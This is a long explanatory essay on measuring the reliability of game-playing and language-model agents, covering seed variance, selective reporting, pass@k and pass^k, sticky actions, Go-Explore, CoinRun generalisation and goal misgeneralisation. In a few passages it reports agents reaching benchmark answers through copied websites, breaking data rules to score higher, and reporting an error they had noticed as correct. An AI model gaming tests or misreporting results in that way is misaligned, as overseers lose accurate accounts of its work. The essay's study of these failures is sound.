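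This kind of reporting has distorted comparisons between algorithms. The paper on CURL, one of the five algorithms in the Atari study, reported the best of ten evaluations made during training, and CURL appeared to beat DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. The paper on another algorithm, SUNRISE, reported the best of eight settings tried on each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER, using a dummy setting that had no effect, and reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

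A developer who expects people to use only the best agent can reasonably focus on its score if the method is described as "train five agents and keep the best". One trial of that method consists of five training runs, so to learn how well it usually works, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure several times and run a new test on each winner.

Selection can also affect an average. *RLiD* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, chose its training recipe partly on the result of the run with seed 0, so including that run could inflate the average. It also reported the average of the two later seeds separately, which avoids this problem, but two runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

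### What an interval over training runs covers

An interval calculated from several training runs describes the training method. It helps a researcher who wants to train a new agent, but it does not show how reliable any one finished agent is. Suppose a team trains five agents, and four win 90% of their games while one never wins. The average win rate is 72%, but none of the five agents wins at that rate. Someone who downloads one of them needs to know that agent's own success rate, which has to be measured by running it repeatedly.

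*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that every Dreamer agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. This is good evidence that the training method works across repeated runs. But an agent would count as a success if it found a single diamond in those 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, so the result does not show how often a trained Dreamer finds a diamond in a half-hour game.

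The interval also covers only the games or levels in the experiment. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, to estimate how an algorithm might do on a different set of games, the intervals became much wider. More training runs would not have removed the extra uncertainty, which came from differences between games. The main results in *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of Minecraft agents that learn from experience, use five agent seeds in one fixed world, so they do not cover new worlds.

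### Recent evidence from language-model agents

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied an agent built on a language model that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent acted as if it had already switched on the filter for remote work, so it never clicked the button. They trained it to correct this mistake, repeating the same update five times. The five resulting agents took the correct action on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of a set of held-out screens. These figures measure one step, not whether the agent completed its task.

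In an earlier draft of the study, Sahu and Pandey reported no correct clicks in 14 attempts and concluded that this kind of training could not fix the problem. They withdrew that conclusion after repeating the training. They also withdrew a neat curve that showed performance rising with more training examples, because the pattern disappeared when they trained on other samples of data.

A further experiment combined three separately collected batches of training data with eight seeds. On the Indeed task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for at most 10%. Much of the remainder came from unexplained differences between runs. In Breakout, the agent collects its data as it learns, so a new seed also changes the data. Here the researchers collected the data before training, so repeating a run properly means repeating the data collection too. When they took samples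 from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation halved and the worst failures disappeared.

On this task, about 40% of runs seemed to cluster near a success rate of 9% and the rest near 80%. This pattern rests on only ten runs, but if it is real, almost no run scores near the overall average. Small experiments can easily miss such a pattern. If 30% of training runs fail, there is a 34% chance that three runs will include no failure, compared with 3% for ten runs.

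Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with this much variation, a single-run comparison would get the direction of a real 7.7-point improvement wrong 33% to 44% of the time. They took the size of the improvement from another study and the variation from their own hardest task, so the estimate may not apply to the other study. On an easier task, which required their agent to stop after placing an order, five runs averaged 97% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

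Other recent results vary less across seeds. *DAGent* (2026), which presents an agent that researches questions, trained each version with three seeds. The agent's standard deviations stayed below 1.6 points, and no seed reversed the ranking of the two training methods compared. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents try to improve a small language model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, though the largest was 6.9. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If results follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from about half to about six times the measured one.

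Even a moderate spread matters when the claimed improvements are small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with the same recipe to see how much its score would change. The variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance, the only kind many papers report. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accordingly treats a two-point accuracy gain from one seed as indefensible.

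Some papers still rely on single runs. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which tests a training method on simulated household and shopping tasks, every original result in the main text comes from one run with seed 0. The paper discloses this and adds some experiments with two seeds, so readers can see that the comparison rests on few runs.

### The cost of more runs

The main objection to repeating training is the computing time it takes. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, with the standard amount of play, take over 1,000 days on one graphics chip. Their own study used 2,400 to 3,600 chip-days, even though each agent played for only a few hours. Training Dreamer on Minecraft once takes nine days on one chip. If every paper had to include 100 runs, only rich laboratories could publish, and they would test fewer ideas.

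Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by using better statistics, such as the interquartile mean. They can also choose more carefully what to vary. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) considered an ideal comparison that repeats the whole development process, including the search for good settings. They found that a comparison using 51 times less computing power came closer to this ideal when it varied more sources of chance at once.

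Other statistical improvements save much less. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained 450 image classifiers and used a measurement from early in each run to explain some of the variation in the final scores. With 50 runs per model, this narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons by at most 8.8%, about the same as adding ten runs. With ten runs per model, it widened all nine intervals because there were too few runs to estimate the adjustment reliably.

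Reducing the variation between training runs may save more. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a threefold reduction like the one Bjorck and colleagues achieved would cut the number of runs to about a ninth. They had to train many agents to find the cause of the variation, but other researchers can use their fix without repeating that work.

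The variation between training runs can't be calculated from a single run. Testing the finished agent 10,000 times would measure that agent precisely, but it wouldn't show whether an agent trained with a different seed would learn to play at all. A company that can afford to train a large model only once can make well-supported claims about that model, but it has little evidence about how often the same training would produce another as good.

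## Repeated attempts by the same finished agent

Training seeds no longer matter once an agent is finished, but a language-model agent may still succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even if the model, harness and task are unchanged.

The best measurements of this variation come from coding and computer use, where an attempt usually takes minutes and software can check the result. A long game can take days, and a single attempt may cost hundreds of dollars. The causes of the variation also apply to games, but the success rates measured in coding and computer use do not.

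### Why identical attempts turn out differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less likely token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

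In practice it does not, because computer chips round their results and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a chip rounds every total to two decimal places. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.01, and adding 1.00 gives 1.01. Servers handle many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

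One different token can then change everything that follows, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at temperature 0 to add a feature to Django, a popular web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one attempt continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code generally. The first attempt searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

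Attempts usually diverge this early. For one model, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the normal temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, in records thousands of tokens long. This measure counts every difference, including wording changes that do not affect the outcome, so it shows when attempts begin to differ, not when their outcomes are decided.

Timing also causes results to vary between attempts. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, tested GPT-6 Astra on desktop tasks, which it carried out using screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions. Ordinary test software takes two or three seconds to return a screenshot after an action. The researchers built a version that takes 28 milliseconds or less, and the model sometimes received a screenshot before the program had reacted. After it opened a "Save As" window, for example, the screenshot didn't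 show the window, so the model had to ask for another. With the faster software, the number of tasks that succeeded on some attempts and failed on others rose from two to five out of 50. That increase could easily be chance, but the timing problem is real and would matter more in a game that keeps running while the model thinks. Pausing the game between moves, as the enthusiast who connected GPT-6 Astra to Portal did, largely removes the problem.

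An agent's results can also vary if it uses a model over the internet, because the company hosting the model can change its software at any time without changing the model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, could not rule this out in their experiments and note that their readers can't either.

### Ten runs on 500 coding tasks

Bjarnason and his co-authors measured the combined effect of these causes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. An agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The models have freely available weights and date from 2025, so they score well below current agents.

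Developers usually report the score from one run through all the tasks. In this experiment, the highest and lowest of the ten scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in one harness. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, an agent that is truly 2 points better than another would score lower in about one in six single-run comparisons. Many published improvements are no larger than 2 points, so the researchers recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs.

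Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness, and for some it increased it. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Developers who choose temperature 0 to make their results repeatable may therefore get a weaker agent whose results vary just as much.

The spread is only a few points because each score averages over 500 tasks, where lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs disagree on roughly a fifth of the individual tasks, with each run solving some that the other fails. A playthrough of a game is a single task, so its result has no such averaging to reduce the effect of luck.

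### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers use both pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k increases, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

Researchers estimate both from a larger number of attempts, m. If an agent succeeded on c of its m attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

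pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and equals zero if b is larger than a. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds on four of ten attempts, and we want to estimate how it would do in three. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts out of ten. All three fail in 20 of them, so pass@3, the estimated chance of at least one success, is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. All three succeed in four of them, so pass^3, the estimated chance of three successes, is 4/120, or 3.3%.

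Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.4³, or 6.4%, overestimates pass^3 on average. The observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and cubing enlarges the high errors more than the low ones. Counting sets of three different attempts avoids this problem, but this method requires k to be no larger than m, so it cannot estimate pass^5 from three attempts.

Pass@5 suits a programmer who can use automated tests to find which of five answers works. Pass^5 is more informative for an agent that answers customers or plays a tournament, where every attempt counts.

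DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts in one of the harnesses. On average, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). It would solve about 37% only some of the time and about 47% never. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a success rate of 63.5% in the other harness, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

For Devstral-2, five attempts at each task did not make up for using the less suitable harness. With that harness, it solved 35.4% of tasks on one attempt at temperature 0 and about 60% in at least one of five attempts. With the other harness, it solved 63.8% on a single attempt.

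### What the average hides

Agents with the same success rate can have very different reliability. For example, three agents could each succeed on 80% of attempts overall. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on the others. The third always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
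|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% on half, 60% on half | 80% | 99.5% | 54% |
| 100% on four-fifths, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For the first agent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For the second, it is the average of 1 and 0.6⁵, or 54%. All three agents would score near 80% on a single run through the tasks, so one such run is not enough to distinguish them.

The third agent is the easiest to work with, because its user can learn which tasks to give it. The first agent is best for someone who can check the answers and try again. If the tasks were levels of a game, the first agent would eventually finish all of them, while the third would never get past the first level it could not handle.

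Real agents fall between these extremes. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. If it always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, both would be 34.4%. The actual figures of 52.9% and 15.5% show that some tasks are much easier for it than others, and that its success on a large share of them depends on luck.

### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

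Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers do not judge a system by its average performance alone. They divide reliability into four parts, which they measure with 12 statistics:

| Part | What it asks | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Five runs of every task |
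| Robustness | Does it cope with small disturbances? | Reworded instructions, failing tools, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | Asking the agent how confident it was after each task |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Another language model looked for broken rules |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service worker, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

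Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. The components of the score also improved unevenly. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. Most coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when the same instructions were worded differently. On repeated attempts, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

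Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that agents will become reliable as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. They accept this for a perfect agent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The table of imaginary agents above supports their second point. Whether the first holds depends on the tasks, since agents can get close to perfect on easy ones.

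The headline comparison also depends on how the researchers built the reliability score. It weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and leaves out safety because averaging it in could hide rare disasters. An outside review on PREreview praised the study but objected that the right weights depend on the use, and that some of the 12 statistics may partly measure the same thing. It also questioned whether a model's own report of its confidence is a good guide. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 out of 1 for every agent, so that part of the score could hardly have risen as fast as accuracy.

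Consistency is the part most relevant to repeated attempts. For each task, the researchers take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on four of five runs scores 0.36. The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it. The researchers also found that agents had been able to reach the answers to GAIA, in some cases by going straight to a website that hosted a copy. The researchers blocked the routes they found.

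With the corrected formula, the tracker's table is more encouraging than the summary. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on 75% to 80% of attempts, have consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, meaning that two runs of the same task give different results about 8% to 12% of the time. Most of the less accurate agents score between 0.55 and 0.73. The exception is the least accurate agent, which succeeds on only 17% of attempts but scores 0.80, mainly because it fails the same tasks every time. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret without success rates.

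### An agent that gives nearly the same result every time

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Aggarwal and colleagues' September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that some later agents are much more consistent, at least on short tasks. They ran the model five times, at its lowest reasoning setting, on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop computer jobs such as tidying a spreadsheet. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none.

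| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five | All five if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 50% |

Two runs of GPT-6 Astra would give different results on fewer than 2% of these tasks. It is close to the third imaginary agent, which either can do a task or cannot, so running it again hardly helps. Both of its isolated failures happened in the first run. This may be a coincidence, since two failures would fall in the same run by chance one time in five, or something may have gone wrong in that session.

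The model's approach varied between runs. On one task, cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, all five runs succeeded, taking seven, six, five, six and two rounds of actions. The longest run entered formulas row by row, while the shortest filled the whole column at once. Attempts can thus diverge early and still reach the same result, if the agent is good enough to succeed in several ways.

This is good evidence about GPT-6 Astra on tasks like these, but the tasks were short, taking the model about 90 seconds each on average, with six rounds of actions. Five runs are also too few to show how reliable the model is on any single task, since five successes out of five are compatible with a success rate as low as 48%. The evidence comes from the tasks taken together. On the 44 tasks that the model completed at least once, it succeeded in 218 of 220 attempts.

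### When success is a matter of degree

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, also from September 2026, seems to support the opposite view. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which airline flights will leave late, and asked them to improve it. Each run allowed up to 40 experiments. The score was the chance that the finished program ranked a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The original program scored 0.715.

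The researchers combined three harnesses with two models and ran each combination 52 times under the same settings. Scores varied more between runs of the same combination than between the combinations' averages. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, while the best and worst averages differed by only 0.0095. Comparing two harnesses on the same model by their averages over three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time. Very little of the variation between runs came from measurement, because retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

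The two results are compatible because one study counts successes and the other measures quality. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, the weakest by only 0.0007. If Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had recorded only whether the agent made the program better, they would have reported 302 successes out of 302 and called the agents perfectly consistent. The two studies do not show how consistent GPT-6 Astra would be on the flight task, because they used different models and because a desktop task has a definite end, while a prediction program can always get better.

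An agent that finishes a game on every attempt has a pass^k of 100%, however much its playing time varies. Cost can also vary widely between runs with the same setup. In an earlier part of the study, three runs of the same agent cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

Keeping the best of several attempts worked well in this experiment, as long as the researchers first rejected runs that broke the task's rules on the use of data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, for example by training on a file meant only for checking the program, and those ten included the seven highest scores. With those runs rejected, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score from 0.741 to 0.749. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. On flights from a later year, the gain from choosing among three attempts shrank to about a quarter of its original size, so part of the gain was specific to the year the agents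 had worked with.

When a developer posts the fastest of many playthroughs, that run may be the one in which the agent found a bug in the game or a gap in the harness. Somebody has to check for that before comparing times.

### What carries over to long games

Small differences have far more time to grow in a long game than in a 90-second desktop task. The closest comparison among these studies is *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose 106 tasks in business software mostly take more than 100 steps, with partial credit for checkpoints within each task. For the four models tested repeatedly, keeping the best of three attempts raised the score by about 8 points, so luck clearly mattered. The models are from the first half of 2026, and even the best completed fewer than 4% of the tasks in full.

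Shi and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to small risks that add up over many checkpoints, as in the earlier example of Minecraft's thirteen steps. They also found that agents passed fewer of the later checkpoints than the early ones. Agents may lose track as a task goes on, but later steps often depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can also cause later failures. In one task, an agent registered a customer as a person instead of a company, and that mistake alone caused four later checks to fail.

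Unlike business software, games often force the player to correct a mistake. A locked door in Pokémon, for example, stays locked until the player finds the key. In such games, as in the Minecraft run, unreliability mostly slows the agent down. In one accounting task, by contrast, the program accepted a bill with the wrong date, and the agent, which had noticed the error, later reported the date as correct.

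Games also have chance events, such as encounters with wild creatures in Pokémon, whereas a coding task starts from the same files every time. Attempts at a long game could therefore vary either more or less than attempts in the coding studies, depending on how random the game is and how much errors set the agent back.

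## Changed starts, levels and rules within one game

An agent that succeeds on every attempt may still depend on things that stayed the same each time, such as the position of a door or the colour of an enemy. Researchers test for this by changing one feature of the game and running the finished agent again.

### Memorised button presses

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the standard software for testing agents on Atari games also started each game in the same state every time. The same button presses at the same moments therefore always led to the same result. An agent could score well by finding one good sequence of presses and replaying it, without reacting to the screen.

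Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier study with a different scoring method, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

They then introduced "sticky actions". At every step, the game has a fixed chance, 25% in their tests, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This barely affects an agent that responds to the screen, because the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. But a memorised sequence soon gets out of step with the game. If a sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about one in 300.

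The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the normal versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by about 90% or more, while DQN's fell by at most 11%. Both programs had also trained with sticky actions for this second test, so the Brute failed despite having a chance to adapt.

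Researchers previously used a milder test, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the start of each game. This breaks a single memorised sequence, but the game is still fully predictable after the wait, and Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute continue to do well. In some games, such as Freeway, the wait has no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is too harsh, because it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent that stops pressing the button before it reaches the edge will probably stay on.

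### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a tomb, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are so rare that an agent pressing buttons at random almost never earns any, so it has little to learn from. In November 2018 researchers at Uber announced Go-Explore, a method that had scored over 2 million. The human record was 1,219,200, and the best earlier algorithm averaged 11,347.

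The 2 million figure was a best score. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports an average of 469,209. That version used some knowledge of the game, because the researchers had written code to read the character's position, room, level and keys from the screen. Without that knowledge, the average was 35,410.

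In the first of its two phases, Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, presses buttons at random, and adds any new situations to the archive. This phase uses no neural network and produces long sequences of button presses that work only if nothing changes. In the second phase, a network learns to play from the screen by practising along these sequences, with a random wait at the start of each game.

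In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018), the games researcher Julian Togelius objected that Go-Explore replaced learning with search, which was possible only because the game is predictable and the researchers could reset it at will. He thought the method might suit warehouse robots if the warehouse layout never changed.

Lehman and colleagues had tested their networks with random waits but not with sticky actions. A week after the announcement, they ran the same networks with sticky actions, and later they trained new ones to cope with them:

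| Test | With game knowledge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018: random waits | 469,209 | 35,410 |
| 3 December: same networks, sticky actions | 72,543 | 19,540 |
| 12 December: networks trained with sticky actions | 281,264 | 33,836 |
| 2020 study: sticky actions | 1,731,645 | 43,791 |

The first networks lost 85% and 45% of their scores, so they had relied heavily on exact timing. They still beat every earlier algorithm, which a purely memorised sequence could not have done.

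The 85% drop also makes the loss of skill look larger than it was. From the third level on, the levels are nearly identical, so a good agent keeps scoring until it fails. The networks with game knowledge originally cleared 29 levels on average. If the chance of clearing a level is constant, they cleared 29 of every 30 levels they attempted. An agent that clears 9 of every 11 averages only 4.5 levels, about 85% fewer.

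The last row comes from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020). The agent's average score with game knowledge was above the human record under the standard time limit, which the researchers had extended for the 2018 announcement. They avoided the selection problem of reporting the best checkpoint's original score by testing that checkpoint again on 1,000 new games and reporting the new result.

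Togelius's objection still applied to the first phase, which used a predictable game. Lehman and colleagues replied that this is acceptable when a simulator is available and only the finished agent has to cope with randomness. They agreed that some problems, such as learning directly in the real world, require a method that also handles randomness during learning. Ecoffet and colleagues later built a version that returns to earlier situations by playing rather than by restoring a saved game. With game knowledge, it averaged 97,728, far below the main version's score but more than eight times the previous record, so Go-Explore's success did not come only from restoring saved games.

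All of these tests used the same rooms, and an agent that handles small delays perfectly can still fail to find its way through a tomb with a different layout.

### New levels and the generalisation gap

To test an agent on new layouts, researchers need many levels of the same game. In procedural generation, a program builds each level from an environment seed, following rules about where platforms, pits and monsters can go. Researchers train the agent on some seeds and hold out the others for testing. The generalisation gap is the agent's performance on the training levels minus its performance on the held-out levels.

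Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. Every agent had the same amount of practice, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The researchers then measured how many levels each agent completed:

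| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |

The first agent fails a third of new levels and the last fails almost none, yet the first would look slightly better in a video of each agent playing the levels it trained on. These figures are averages over five training runs, each with a newly generated set of levels.

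The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the game. Agents trained on 16,000 random mazes solved 99.2% of them but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap did not close until agents were trained on 128,000 mazes.

Researchers need to report an agent's score on new levels along with the gap, because an agent with a smaller gap can still do worse on new levels. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels had a gap of 1.7 points and completed 87.6% of new levels. The larger network, trained on 2,000 levels, had a gap of 6.9 points but completed 90.9%.

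Sticky actions are no substitute for new levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that adding randomness during training improved results on new CoinRun levels, but they also cite maze research in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to stop agents from memorising the training levels.

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen collection. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents strongly overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, learning details that did not help on other levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

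The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in most commercial games. Each attempt began at level one, and the agent moved on only when it completed a level. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the 20th. When the researchers put levels in a random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their progress had looked steady during training.

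The held-out levels in these experiments came from the same generator as the training levels, so they can show whether an agent copes with a new arrangement of the same elements. If every level the generator makes shares a feature, such as a coin at the right-hand end, an agent can depend on that feature and still have no generalisation gap.

### Easier versions of Atari games

Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by changing the game's rules or appearance. If they make the game harder, a lower score is difficult to interpret, because people might do worse too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore mostly made games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

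Pong is their clearest example. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. In one variation, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The ball is still visible and the agent needs to make the same movements as before, but agents that play ordinary Pong well do much worse because they learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influence such an agent had not revealed this, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

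In other variations, the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway are parked, or the monkeys and falling coconuts in Kangaroo are gone. In Space Invaders, the player's shields are shifted one or three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice.

Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people, at least eight per game, on one variation of each of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. The agents lost much of their score in most of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in ten of the 15. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, but they still learned to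 rely on details of the original games.

This is strong evidence that some agents with superhuman scores rely on details that a person would ignore. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results are weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Across a larger set of variations of 17 games, IMPALA's average was still above that of expert human players. The paper's title is also broader than its claim, since a footnote defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to such simplifications.

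The comparison with people was uneven in two ways. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A group that played the original game twice would have shown how much. People could also keep learning while they played the variation, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. For example, an agent that has learned to wait for a car to pass might wait forever in front of a parked one, while a person would soon walk round it.

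Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, and one type lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops in score.

### The moved coin

In all of these tests, a low score could mean that the agent no longer knew how to play. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. The agent still plays skilfully but pursues the wrong goal, whereas in a capability failure it does nothing sensible in the new situation.

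Agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level when tested on levels where it was somewhere else. They still jumped over pits and avoided monsters. They had apparently learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin throughout training.

Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed this, however many were used, because an agent whose goal is to reach the coin and an agent whose goal is to move right would both score close to 100%, with no generalisation gap.

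Even the score on levels with moved coins can wrongly suggest that an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent running right often touches it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the first agent being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues estimated a similar baseline by making the coin invisible.

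They found the same pattern in other games:

- **A maze with cheese.** During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.
- **A maze with a yellow line.** The agent learned to go to a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time.

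The agent's choice of the yellow gem was not clearly a mistake, because nothing in its training indicated whether shape or colour mattered. A person with the same experience might also have chosen the gem. The same is partly true of the coin, though people know from other games that coins are worth collecting. The tests do refute the claim that training with a reward for coins is enough to produce an agent that seeks coins.

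The problem was fairly easy to fix in CoinRun. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more often in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Other games may need much more variety. In the cheese maze, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

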